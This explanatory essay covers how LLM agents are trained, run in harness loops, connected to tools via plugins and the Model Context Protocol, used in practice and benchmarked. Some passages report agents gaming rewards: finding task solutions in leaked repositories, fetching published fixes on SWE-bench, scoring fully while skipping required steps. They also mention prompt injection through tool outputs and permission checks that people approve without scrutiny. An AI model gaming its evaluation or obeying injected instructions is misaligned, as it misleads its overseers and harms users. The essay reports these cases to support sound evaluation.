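Training on outcomes looks like a way to produce goal-directed agents. When a model learns from rewards, an action becomes more likely because attempts that included it went better than others, and goal-directed action is also chosen for its consequences. When a model learns by imitation, an action becomes more likely because it appeared in the examples, whether or not it worked. For most of its final supervised stage, for example, the K2-Horizon team trained on all the trajectories it had generated, including unsuccessful ones.

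Imitation and reinforcement learning differ less sharply than this suggests. Toolformer learned by imitation, but only from calls whose results had passed a test of usefulness. The K2-Horizon team ended its supervised stage by repeating only the correct trajectories, which also selects actions by their outcomes. Whoever produced the examples may also have been pursuing a goal, and a model that copies the examples closely enough might learn whatever made them effective. Reinforcement learning, in turn, can only reinforce actions that the model already takes at least occasionally.

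A more serious problem is that the argument uses "chosen" in two senses. Training favours some actions over others based on what happened in past attempts, which explains why the model has a certain tendency. It doesn't explain how the model picks its next action, which determines whether that action is goal-directed. Evolution presumably favoured blinking when something flies at the face because it protects the eyes, but people don't have to think about protecting their eyes to blink.

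A model's rewarded behaviour could come from learned habits, such as checking a record before changing it or trying the next slot when one is busy. With enough of these habits, a system could move a meeting correctly in most circumstances without representing the moved meeting as a goal. The training update only changes the probability of tokens in particular contexts, so it is compatible with the model having learned either habits or a goal.

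*K2-Horizon* shows how hard it is to tell from behaviour alone whether a model is imitating its training examples or acting because it expects the action to get the task done. The team tested its model in a terminal where commands can hang. Before reinforcement learning, the model got stuck in loops of interrupting and restarting commands in 12.9 percent of trials. Afterwards it still did so in 11.6 percent, although it rarely repeated exactly the same commands. The loops almost disappeared after the final supervised stage, when the model learned to wait. The team attributes this change to the supervised examples from this terminal, in which the agent had waited in 70.1 percent of the turns that followed unchanged output. Someone who saw only the finished model might instead conclude that it waits because it expects waiting to get the task done. Imitation doesn't fully explain the waiting,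 since the model had begun to wait more often during reinforcement learning, which included no examples from this terminal.

The K2-Horizon team varied the names and descriptions of the tools between tasks for the search and office-work copies, and both copies still improved, so they can't just have memorised a sequence of tool names. The telecom results in *MUA-RL* also show some transfer to a new domain, though a general habit, such as checking before acting, would transfer too. Still, the more varied the tasks are, the more separate habits a model would need, and at some point it may be more efficient to represent the desired outcome and work out which steps lead to it. Outcome-based training is therefore a reason to expect goal-directed action, but a fairly weak one unless researchers also run tests in which they change the circumstances or examine the model's internals.

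Even if this training produces a goal, it might not be the one the developers intended, because training rewards any behaviour that scores well. The K2-Horizon team accidentally gave its training environments access to private repositories, where agents could find the solutions to their tasks. Zhao and colleagues dropped a requirement that the agent tell the customer certain facts, because it interfered with learning the right calls. Without such a requirement, an agent that moved the meeting but never told the user would earn the full reward.

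## How do single calls become an agent?

However a model learned to make calls, it still produces one output at a time. Ordinary software turns those outputs into a long attempt at a task, and that software can be very short:

```
context = instructions + tool schemas + user's request
repeat up to 20 times:
    action = model(context)
    context = context + action
    if action is a message to the user:
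        stop
    observation = execute(action)
    context = context + observation
stop and report that the limit was reached
```

The model runs only in the third line. A programmer wrote the rest, including the limit of 20 and the rule that a message to the user ends the run.

### Policies and feedback

A **policy** is a mapping from everything that has happened so far to the next action. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, write the context at step t as

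cₜ = (o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, oₜ)

where each o is an observation, such as the user's request or a tool's result, and each a is an action. The policy π(aₜ | cₜ) gives the probability of each possible next action in that context.

In the meeting example, o₁ is the user's request, a₁ is the forecast call and o₂ is the forecast. If o₂ is an 80 percent chance of rain, the model might assign a probability of 0.95 to requesting Friday's calendar. If o₂ is a 10 percent chance, it might assign 0.95 to telling the user that the meeting can stay where it is. The model's parameters are the same in both cases, and only the context differs.

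Engineers call this feedback. A garden sprinkler on a timer runs "open loop", because it comes on whether or not the soil is wet. Adding a sensor that keeps it off when the soil is wet closes the loop. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) applies these terms to agents, describing the model as an open-loop policy and the harness as the controller that closes the loop.

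A system can't adjust its actions to circumstances without feedback, so an agent needs a feedback loop to act toward a goal. But a sprinkler with a sensor also has feedback, so the loop isn't enough to show that an agent has goals in any interesting sense.

### ReAct

Yao and colleagues added another kind of action, in which the model writes a thought instead of calling a tool. A thought is ordinary text that changes nothing in the outside world but becomes part of the context for the next step. In the meeting example, a thought might be "Rain is likely, so I need a free hour on Friday." Their method, ReAct, is named for "reasoning" and "acting".

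For their main tests, the researchers used Google's PaLM-540B without further training. They put one to six worked examples in the prompt, each a human-written sequence of thoughts, actions and results. For comparison, they made a reasoning-only prompt by deleting the actions and results from the examples, and an acting-only prompt by deleting the thoughts.

Two of their tests used a simple Wikipedia search tool. HotpotQA asks questions that draw on more than one article, and Fever asks whether a claim is true. The other two were ALFWorld, a text game about finding and using household objects, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. Reasoning alone can't play a game or buy anything, so the researchers ran it only on the first two. The table gives the percentage of successes:

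| Test | Reasoning only | Acting only | ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 29.4 | 25.7 | 27.4 |
| Fever | 56.3 | 58.9 | 60.9 |
| ALFWorld (best of six prompts) | – | 45 | 71 |
| WebShop | – | 30.1 | 40.0 |

ReAct beat acting alone on every test, by a wide margin on the two that needed many steps. On HotpotQA, though, it scored below reasoning alone, and even below answering directly without reasoning or searching (28.7).

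Yao and colleagues read a sample of the HotpotQA transcripts to find out why. With reasoning alone, 56 percent of the failures came from made-up facts. ReAct had no failures of that kind, but 47 percent of its failures were reasoning errors, including cases where the model kept repeating the same thought and action. In another 23 percent, the search returned nothing useful. The two methods had different weaknesses, and combining them raised the score to 35.1. The combined system used ReAct first and, if it ran out of steps, fell back on a majority vote among 21 reasoning-only answers.

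*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes ReAct's gains on tasks like ALFWorld to the close resemblance between the worked examples and the task, rather than to the mixing of thoughts and actions. It reports that even swapping in synonyms affected performance. If so, ReAct's results are weak evidence that the model was planning, since a model with a near-identical example to follow has little planning to do. The objection applies less to current agents, which learn to reason between calls during training and usually work without an example of the task.

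### AutoGPT and the agents of 2023

In March 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the game developer Toran Bruce Richards published AutoGPT, an open-source program that ran the model in a loop. The user entered an objective and up to five sub-goals. GPT-4 then divided the work into tasks and carried them out with tools for browsing the web and managing files. AutoGPT became the top trending project on the code-sharing site GitHub.

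AutoGPT was much less useful than its popularity suggested. *DANA* (2024) reports that it often got stuck in loops and did poorly on precise work such as coding, and that its nested task lists grew so large that they were slow and expensive to work through. GPT-4 input then cost at least 3 cents per thousand tokens, so a hundred calls with 5,000 tokens of context came to at least $15. Developers blamed many of the loops on the model's short context. Once a finished step dropped out of the context, the model had no record of it and might repeat it.

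In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) tested four agents of this type on 12 tasks. The easiest was to find a password in a file system, and one of the hardest was to steal a student's login with a phishing email (the student had agreed to take part). The agents completed only the easiest tasks. They often proposed plausible plans and carried out many of the steps, but they couldn't overcome the difficulties that came up. In the phishing task, the agent researched a different person with the same name, then used what it found to personalise the email. Feedback didn't correct this mistake, because the later results gave the model no reason to question the earlier one.

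These agents already had a loop, tools and thoughts, and three of the four could delegate work to copies of themselves. They probably lacked a model that could make good use of all this.

### A task with a failed call

Suppose a user again asks to move Thursday's outdoor meeting to Friday if rain is likely. This time the meeting belongs to a weekly series, and the calendar doesn't allow anyone to move a single event in a series. A current agent might make six calls:

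| Call | Result | What the model decides | What the programmer fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Get Thursday's forecast | 80 percent chance of rain | To check the weather first | Which tools exist |
| 2. Get Friday's calendar | Three o'clock busy, four free | To go on, since rain is likely | Reading needs no approval |
| 3. Move the meeting to Friday at four | Error: can't move one event in a series | To pick four o'clock | Errors go back to the model as text |
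| 4. Create a meeting on Friday at four | Created | To replace the move with two other calls | What details a new event needs |
| 5. Cancel Thursday's meeting | Cancelled | To cancel only after creating | The user must approve cancellations |
| 6. Get the calendar for both days | One meeting, on Friday | To check the outcome | A limit of 20 calls |

The first three calls follow the obvious plan, until the error rules it out. The model then writes a new plan into its context, perhaps as the thought "I can't move this event, so I'll create a new one and cancel the old one," and its next two calls follow that plan. Creating the new meeting first is sensible, because if that call had also failed, Thursday's meeting would still be in place.

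This is a bigger change than filling in an argument named in an error message, because this error came with no suggested remedy. But creating a copy and deleting the original is a common workaround, and the model may just have learned it as a habit.

The revision also depended on the programmer's choice to let the run continue after the first error. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a harness that lets the model continue even when the container that executes its code crashes. The harness reports the crash as a failed tool call, and if Claude retries, the system sets up a new container. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains how evaluators can use the same mechanism. They inject errors or empty results, then record whether the agent retries, switches tools, explains the problem to the user or breaks down.

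### Fixed workflows and model-chosen steps

A programmer could also have fixed the order of the steps. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* calls this a workflow, in which models and tools follow paths written in code, and reserves "agent" for systems in which the model directs its own steps. For the meeting, a workflow could be a script that moves it when rain is likely and uses the model only to write the message to the guests. This would be cheap to run and predictable, but it would fail on a recurring meeting unless the programmer had planned for one. Anthropic recommends the simplest design that works, and suggests agents for problems where nobody can predict how many steps are needed.

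Many systems fall between the two. A workflow can use a model to sort customers' messages and send each to a different process. It can have one model write a draft and another criticise it, with the two steps repeated until the draft is good enough. It can also have a central model divide a task among other models.

Letting the model choose its steps doesn't always improve the results. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) compared five designs on banking-conduct cases, using four models. Averaged over the models, the design with a reviewer did best, handling 92.1 percent of cases correctly. The worst design, in which the model could read the bank's policy only by searching for it, handled 87.3 percent correctly. The fixed pipeline and the free tool loop both scored in between.

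The harness can even take over part of working out what the user wants. Suresh Babu and Shukla (2026), in *GIST-CMTF*, built a system that turns a request such as "handle my dentist appointment" into a ranked list of possible end states, such as a cancelled or rescheduled appointment. If one is clearly the most likely, the system shows the model only the next tool needed to reach it. Otherwise, the only available action is to ask the user. On 120 tasks with seven models, this succeeded 97.0 percent of the time, compared with 80.1 percent for a version that always acted on the most likely end state. The share of runs that carried out the wrong goal fell from 19.4 to 2.5 percent. Such a system has an explicit goal, but the software around the model stores it and picks the tools that lead to it.

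### What a current harness adds

Most additions to the basic loop deal with the length of the context. Each call sends the whole history again, so if every step adds 1,000 tokens, the hundredth call sends 100,000 tokens and the whole run sends about five million. Bolin explains that Codex limits the computation this requires by only adding to the end of the context, which lets OpenAI's servers reuse their earlier work on the unchanged part.

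This saves money but doesn't make room for more text. When the context passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version meant to preserve what has happened so far. Developers call this compaction. A harness can also clear the context completely and start a new agent with a handoff file describing the state of the work. Anthropic used such resets with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to finish its work too early as it approached what it took to be its context limit. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly didn't do this, and the company's engineers dropped the resets.

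Memory outside the context makes these losses less permanent. *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a system in which a log stores every event in the run. The harness can fetch old events from the log and put them back in the context. If the harness crashes, a new one reads the log and continues from the last event. Claude can also write notes to files and read them in later sessions.

Codex gives the model a planning tool called update_plan, which takes a plan and an explanation as arguments. Like a thought in ReAct, a call to this tool can influence the next action without doing any of the task itself, because it puts an up-to-date plan in the context.

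Delegation splits a job among separate agents, each with its own context. An engineer at Anthropic had Claude build a program for making video games, once with a single agent and once with three. In the three-agent version, a planner expanded the one-sentence request into 16 features, a generator wrote the code, and an evaluator clicked through the running program and reported bugs. The single agent produced a game whose characters didn't respond to the controls, while the three agents produced one that worked. But the three-agent version cost more than 20 times as much, and a single comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from dividing the work rather than from the extra spending. The evaluator also needed several rounds of adjustment, because at first it found real faults but approved the work anyway.

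Permissions can be instructions or actual barriers. Codex gives the model instructions about which folders it may write to and when to ask the user, and it also runs the model's shell commands in a sandbox, a restricted environment. The sandbox doesn't cover tools from other suppliers, which have to enforce their own limits. Anthropic keeps passwords and access tokens in a separate store that the model's code can't reach, so a malicious web page can't get them by prompting the model to look for them.

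The last element is the stopping rule. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) lists the rules in several real harnesses. OpenCode and goose, two open-source products, let the model decide when it has finished and don't check whether it has. The much smaller mini-SWE-agent adds a step limit. Leaving out such limits can be expensive. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) scanned the code of 6,549 agent projects and confirmed 68 flaws in 47 of them that could make an agent run without end. One program kept requesting a plan from the model until it received a valid one, with no limit on attempts. The true number of flawed projects may be higher, since the researchers checked only the cases their scanner flagged.

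### How much the harness contributes

Researchers can measure the harness's contribution by running the same model in different harnesses. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in Claude Code (Anthropic's coding product), OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model little more than a command line. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems in open-source software. Liu and Han cut off web access after early runs in which DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix from GitHub in 71 percent of attempts.

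Most earlier comparisons ran each combination of model and harness once, which makes it hard to tell a better harness from a lucky run. So Liu and Han also repeated runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the harness altered the outcome of a median of 13 percent of tasks, as much as rerunning the same harness did. Changing the model altered 26 percent. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of these tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode.

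Some models did much better in one harness than in another. On a larger set of easier tasks, Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two, apparently because OpenCode doesn't prompt the model to continue when a response reaches the length limit. But on the hardest tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) reports that on one test, Claude beat GPT in the OpenHands harness but lost to it in three others, once by 30 points. Training may explain part of this. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which models trained on trajectories from one harness lost up to 29 points in another.

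The harness had a clearer effect on cost. With GLM-5.3-Flash, each solved task cost about three times as much in Claude Code as in OpenCode, with no detectable gain in the number solved. With Claude Opus 5.5, the cost per attempt differed by less than 10 percent between the two harnesses.

Other comparisons give conflicting results on whether the model or the harness matters more. The model mattered much more in *InfoOrgBench* (2026), which tests how well agents organise scattered information, and in *Model or Scaffold?* (2026), an analysis of coding agents. The harness mattered more in *DeltaScience* (2026), which uses scientific problems, and in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*.

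| Comparison | Measure | Harness | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Han | Tasks whose outcome changed | 13% | 26% |
| *InfoOrgBench* | Points of score | −0.7 to +0.6 around the average | 27.2 from lowest to highest |
| *Model or Scaffold?* | Share of the variation in ability | 14% | 81% |
| *DeltaScience* | Points gained from a swap | 11.0 | 5.1 to 6.0 |
| *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* | Points of difference from a swap | 8.5 to 13.0 | 2.5 to 5.0 |

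These figures depend heavily on which models and harnesses the researchers chose. One of the model swaps in *DeltaScience* was between HY4 and HY4 Flash, two versions of the same model, so a small difference is to be expected. The 14 percent in *Model or Scaffold?* comes from a subset in which every model ran in at least two harnesses and every harness ran at least two models. Across all 166 runs, the harness's share was 38 percent. A badly connected harness can also exaggerate the effect. Liu and Han mention one that scored 19.1 percent with a minimal connection to the test and 73.4 percent with a full one.

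Among harnesses that work properly, the choice of model probably matters more than the choice of harness. METR (2026) measured how long a task Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 could handle, and found that neither Claude Code nor Codex did better than METR's default harnesses. One of those defaults is a plain ReAct loop, much like those used by the early agents that failed on most tasks in METR's 2023 tests, so better models must account for much of the progress since then.

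These comparisons don't measure what the loop contributes, because every harness in them has one. Without a loop, even the best model could not have responded to the calendar's error. The harness seems to have less influence on the direction of the model's work. Liu and Han compared the files that agents edited in pairs of attempts at the same task, on a scale where 1 means the same files. Pairs by the same model scored 0.80 in the same harness and 0.79 in different harnesses, while pairs by different models in the same harness scored 0.74.

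## How did deployed products move from plugins to agents?

With the ChatGPT plugins that OpenAI announced on 23 March 2023, the user chose the tools before the conversation began, and most could do fairly little. By late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were selling agents that could work with the files and programs on a person's computer, often without asking for approval at each step.

### ChatGPT plugins

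To offer a plugin, a company wrote two files. The first specified its API, the set of requests that other software can send to its service. The second was a short manifest that gave the address of the specification and described the plugin once for people and once for the model. In OpenAI's example, a to-do list, the description for people was "Manages your TODOs!", while the one for the model explained more plainly what the app was for.

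OpenAI ran two plugins itself and restricted both. The web browser could only send GET requests, which fetch a page, so it could read a website but couldn't submit a form. The code interpreter ran Python programs in a sandbox with no internet access. Only third-party plugins could act on the outside world. These came from twelve partners, including the grocery service Instacart, the messaging service Slack, and Zapier, which connects business programs. The model could only make requests listed in the partner's specification.

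Third-party plugins don't seem to have caught on. In June 2023, Willison reported using the browser and code interpreter every day but not sticking with any third-party plugins. Willison also quoted Matt Rickard's explanation that people who know what they want can often get it with a few clicks on a website, while people who don't know find it hard to steer the model through chat. These are only two people's impressions, but OpenAI dropped the plugins within about a year. Zapier told customers that they couldn't start new conversations with its plugin after 19 March 2024 or continue old ones after 9 April. OpenAI's stated reason, quoted by KnowTechie, was the adoption of GPTs, customised versions of ChatGPT that users could build themselves.

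### Function calling for other developers

Plugins worked only inside ChatGPT, and developers had to join a waitlist to build one. On 13 June 2023, OpenAI began letting developers describe any function to GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4 in their own applications.

Developers could already prompt a model to request actions, as the ReAct experiments had done. The new versions did this more reliably because OpenAI had trained them to. According to OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023), they were trained to detect when a message required a function and to write JSON that matched the function's signature (the names and types of its arguments). For example, given "Email Anya to see if she wants to get coffee next Friday", the model could output a call to a send_email function with a recipient and a message.

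The developer's code ran the call, so developers now decided how much the model could do. OpenAI advised them to ask the user for confirmation before sending an email, posting online or buying something. It also advised them to use only trusted tools, because a tool's output could contain instructions for the model to do something the user hadn't asked for.

### The Model Context Protocol

Developers still had to write separate code to connect each application to each service, so connecting ten applications to 50 services could take 500 pieces of code. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024. With MCP, each service needs a **server**, a program that offers the service's tools in a standard form, and each application needs a **client**, the part of its harness that communicates with servers. Connecting the same ten applications and 50 services takes ten clients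 and 50 servers.

The client first asks the server what tools it has. Leaving out some routine fields, the request and the reply for a forecast tool might look like this:

```json
{"id": 1, "method": "tools/list"}

{"id": 1, "result": {"tools": [{
  "name": "get_forecast",
  "description": "Chance of rain in a city on a weekday.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {"city": {"type": "string"},
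                   "day": {"type": "string"}},
    "required": ["city", "day"]}}]}}
```

The harness puts this description in the model's context, as it would for any other tool. If the model then outputs a call, the client passes it to the server, which replies with the result:

```json
{"id": 2, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "get_forecast",
            "arguments": {"city": "Leeds", "day": "Thursday"}}}

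{"id": 2, "result": {
  "content": [{"type": "text", "text": "Chance of rain: 80 percent"}],
  "isError": false}}
```

The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning the model can find and call them based on the context and the user's request. It also recommends that a person always be able to deny a call, but leaves the design of the approval step to the application.

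A new version of the Model Context Protocol, released in July 2026, changed where an agent keeps track of its work. Previously, the client opened a session with a server, and the server could use it to store information such as the contents of a shopping basket. Now each request is independent. To keep track of a basket, the server gives it an identifier, which the model has to include in later calls. The project behind the protocol argues that this often works better than a hidden session, because the model can reason about the identifiers and pass them between tools. It should also help anyone studying an agent's behaviour, since more of the information the agent depends on is in the transcript.

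Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* describes how the company gave MCP in December 2025 to a fund within the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after open-source software. Anthropic set up the fund with OpenAI and the payments company Block, and MCP's existing maintainers kept control of its development. By then, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Microsoft Copilot had adopted MCP, and developers were downloading its Python and TypeScript software kits 97 million times a month. By July 2026, the Model Context Protocol project counted nearly half a billion monthly downloads, though this figure includes kits for other programming languages.

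The number of MCP servers is a poor guide to how many tools agents can use. Anthropic counted more than 10,000 active public servers in December 2025. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) tested a random sample of 400 locally run servers from a registry of 24,135. Only 48.8 percent started and completed the opening exchange of messages, and most of the others never started.

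Working servers also change quickly. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) reports that the share of working remote servers fell from 72.7 to 52.0 percent in twelve weeks, and that developers had modified or withdrawn 54.6 percent of the original tools by the latest versions. If an agent has learned a fixed sequence of calls to these servers, that sequence may soon stop working.

### From single services to the whole computer

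A tool for a single service limits an agent to the requests that the service's owner planned for. Computer-use tools remove much of that limit. The model receives a screenshot, outputs a mouse click or typing, and receives a new screenshot showing the result, so it can operate websites and programs that have no API and were not designed for agents.

Coding agents get similarly broad access through the command line, where one tool for running commands can edit files, install programs or contact other services. OpenAI released a limited version of Codex in April 2025. By June 2026 it had more than 5 million weekly users, and OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports that about 20 percent were knowledge workers rather than developers.

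Agents also gained more control over which tools they have. Anthropic's tool search lets a model choose tools from a collection of thousands. OpenAI wrote in its notes for July 2026 that ChatGPT can recommend and install a plugin during a conversation, although the software company Alpic had not yet seen ChatGPT do this when it tested the release.

By then, plugins had returned in a different form. A current ChatGPT plugin can combine skills, which are reusable instructions for a type of work, with apps, which connect to outside services through MCP and can take actions such as ordering groceries. In October 2026, OpenAI stopped some business customers from creating new custom GPTs, which had replaced the original plugins, and told them to create plugins instead.

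These plugins now work alongside much more capable agents. Tech Dev Notes' *ChatGPT Web* (2026), a summary of OpenAI's release notes, describes a desktop app that combines ordinary chat, Codex and an agent called ChatGPT Work, which handles long research tasks and work across several apps and files. The app has its own browser and can use local files and other programs. OpenAI also added scheduled tasks, so a run can begin without a new message from the user.

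### What people use agents for

The best evidence on whether agents mostly read or act comes from *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study. Stein used a language model to classify 177,436 tools on public MCP servers by whether they read data, analyse it or change something outside the model. The last group, which Stein calls action tools, rose from 27 to 65 percent of downloads between November 2024 and February 2026, mainly because of tools for controlling browsers and computers. Public servers that can make payments are still a small share of the total, but they grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

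Stein estimated the 65 percent from server downloads, so it isn't the share of agents' calls that change something. Download figures were available for only about a fifth of the servers, and Stein counted each download of a server as one use of every tool on it. One download of a browser server with 20 action tools would count as 20 uses of action tools, even if the agent only used it to read the news. The data also leave out most tools that run remotely, including the connectors built into chatbots. I think the trend is probably real, since the change is so large, but the exact percentage doesn't mean much.

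Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to assess a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from customers who build on the company's models. Only 0.8 percent appeared to take irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. This is compatible with Stein's findings, because editing a file changes something but is usually easy to undo. Almost half of the calls were for software engineering. Anthropic couldn't always tell whether an action was real or part of a simulation.

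Many people who have access to agents still mostly chat. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, analysed OpenAI's usage data up to 11 June 2026 and found that 60.3 percent of turns in Codex and 21.9 percent in ChatGPT involved at least one call to an external tool, where a turn is everything the system does in response to one message. Fewer than 1 percent of active users with personal accounts had used Codex in the previous four weeks, compared with 17.3 percent of those with business accounts. But those who used it used it heavily, and Codex produced 16.5 percent of all output tokens for personal accounts.

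### How long agents run, and who approves their actions

Anthropic found that the median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then fell somewhat. The increase was gradual across model releases, so Anthropic suggests that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements also contributed. Other companies were often more cautious. In a survey that Stein cites, 68 percent of those deploying agents limited how long they ran unsupervised, typically allowing at most ten steps before a person intervened.

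Johnston and colleagues report much larger figures for OpenAI's own staff. On 11 June 2026, the median employee had Codex running for 2.5 hours, and employees at the 99th percentile were averaging about 71 hours a day by running several agents at once. These totals add together separate turns, so they don't show how long any one agent worked without a person stepping in.

A person who approves or corrects every step supplies some of the agent's direction, so the number of approvals matters when judging whether the agent itself is goal-directed. In Anthropic's February data, 73 percent of the sampled tool calls appeared to have a person involved in some way. But Claude Code users relied more on automatic approval as they gained experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20 percent of the time, and those with 750 sessions used it more than 40 percent of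 the time. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users, so they were probably still supervising the agent, but in a different way.

Even when people approve each action, they may not be checking it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of permission requests but rejected 39 percent of plans. This suggests that they put more effort into deciding what the agent should do than into checking each command.

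In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic also replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6 percent of the testers refused it, while an automated check blocked the same commands 89 percent of the time. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. They weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual.

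Anthropic made the automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its non-enterprise plans from 14 August 2026, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. Actions the check classifies as safe now run without a person's approval. When the check blocks an action, Claude can look for another way to do the task or ask the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to requiring the user's approval for each action.

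## How reliably do models act through tools?

When an agent acts without a person's approval, its mistakes go straight into a user's calendar or a customer's account. How much this matters depends on how often the agent makes the right tool call, how often it finishes the whole task, and whether it would succeed again on another attempt.

### The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard

*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) presents the standard test of function calls. Experts wrote some of its functions and requests, and users contributed others. For single calls, the checker usually parses the model's output into an abstract syntax tree, a data structure that separates the function's name from each of its arguments, and compares the parts with an answer key. This method doesn't require anyone to run or host the functions, so the test can cover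 thousands of them.

Suppose the request is for Thursday's forecast in Leeds, and the model outputs this call:

```
get_forecast(day="Thursday", city="Leeds")
```

The checker confirms that the function name is right, every required argument is present and the model hasn't invented any others. Each value must have the right type, here a string, and match one of the accepted answers, which might include both "Leeds" and "Leeds, UK". The order of the arguments doesn't matter. This check is stricter than a harness's validation, because a call for Friday would fail even though the schema allows it.

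The leaderboard also measures whether a model declines to call a function when none of the available functions fits the request. This score means little unless the model also does well on requests that need a call, as the gpt-oss-20b results showed.

Later versions added multi-turn tasks in which calls change a simulated system, such as a set of files. Different sequences of calls can reach the same result, so the checker compares the system's state with the state a correct sequence would have produced. In some of these tasks, the user leaves out a necessary detail, or a function the model needs isn't available at first. Version 4, released in July 2025, added web search and memory.

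Patil and colleagues found in 2025 that the best models excelled at single calls but still had trouble with memory, long tasks and decisions that depend on changing circumstances. The benchmark's current scoring gives most of the weight to these harder parts. According to LLM Reference's *BFCL*, search and memory count for 40 percent, multi-turn tasks for 30 percent, and single calls and declining to make a call for the remaining 30 percent.

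On 26 October 2026, LLM Reference listed scores for 56 model variants, ranging from 7.2 to 77.5. If the leading model got everything right on single calls and on declining to make a call, it averaged about 68 percent on the rest. Its score dates from April, so the newest models may well do better. The site doesn't record which harness the leading model used.

### τ-bench

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built τ-bench at Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents, to test whether an agent can help a customer while following a company's rules. A language model plays the customer, using instructions the agent can't see. The agent has a written policy and tools for reading and changing a database. It must talk to the customer to find out what they want, and call tools to find out what the database contains.

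If the customer asks to cancel a flight, for example, the agent has to look up the booking, check the policy, and either cancel the flight or refuse. A program then compares the final database with the one that the correct actions would have produced. It also searches the agent's messages for any facts that the customer needed to know. The reward is

r = r(database) × r(information)

where each factor is 1 if the agent passes that check and 0 if it doesn't. The agent can take any route to the right result.

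Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may earn a reward of 1 without succeeding at the task. If the policy says to ask for confirmation before returning an item, an agent that skips this step can still earn the full reward.

The original benchmark had 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. GPT-4o, among the best models in 2024, completed fewer than half of the tasks. Its chance of completing the same retail task in all eight attempts was below 25 percent.

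### Succeeding every time

Yao and colleagues introduced a measure of this kind of reliability called **pass^k**, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at the same task. If an agent makes n attempts and succeeds in c of them, the estimate is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. Evaluators then average over the tasks. A similar-looking measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds:

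pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Suppose an agent moves the meeting correctly in six of eight attempts. Its pass^1 is 6/8, or 0.75. There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight attempts, and 15 of them contain only successes, so the estimated pass^4 is 15/70, or 0.21. The two measures move apart quickly as k increases:

| k | pass^k | pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
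| 4 | 0.21 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Raising 0.75 to the fourth power would give 0.32 instead of 0.21. That method overestimates pass^4 on average because 0.75 is an estimate, and an overestimate raises the fourth power more than an equal underestimate lowers it. Counting groups of attempts avoids this bias.

Two agents with the same average success rate can have very different values of pass^k. An agent that always completes three-quarters of the tasks and never the others has a pass^4 of 0.75, and a company could give it only the tasks it can do. An agent that completes each task in six of eight attempts has an estimated pass^4 of only 0.21, and the company cannot safely leave any task to it.

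### More recent scores

Scores on the original τ-bench are now much higher. On 20 August 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first on AnotherWrapper's *tau-bench Retail*, a list of published results, with 91.9 percent.

A successor, τ²-bench, gives the simulated customer tools as well. For example, a phone company's customer might have to change a setting on their own phone, with the agent guiding them. OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* ranked GPT-5.1 first on the airline tasks on 20 November 2026, with 80.0 percent. But OpenRouter, which sends developers' requests to companies that host models, runs this test to compare the hosts, not to find the most capable model. GPT-5.1 was also a year old by then. There is less evidence on the next version, τ³-bench, for which LLM Stats listed only four models in June 2026. The best scored 0.729.

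These lists mostly don't show how often a model succeeds repeatedly. Winata, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *T1-BENCH*, measured this for 12 models on simulated customer-service tasks, which covered services such as flights, hotels and restaurants, alone or in combination. The percentages for three of the models were:

| Model | At least one success in three attempts | Three successes in three attempts |
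|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 61.3 | 41.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.7 | 34.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.0 | 21.0 |

Every model scored zero on the tasks that combined eight or eleven services, but there were only ten such tasks, and Winata and colleagues deliberately made them vague.

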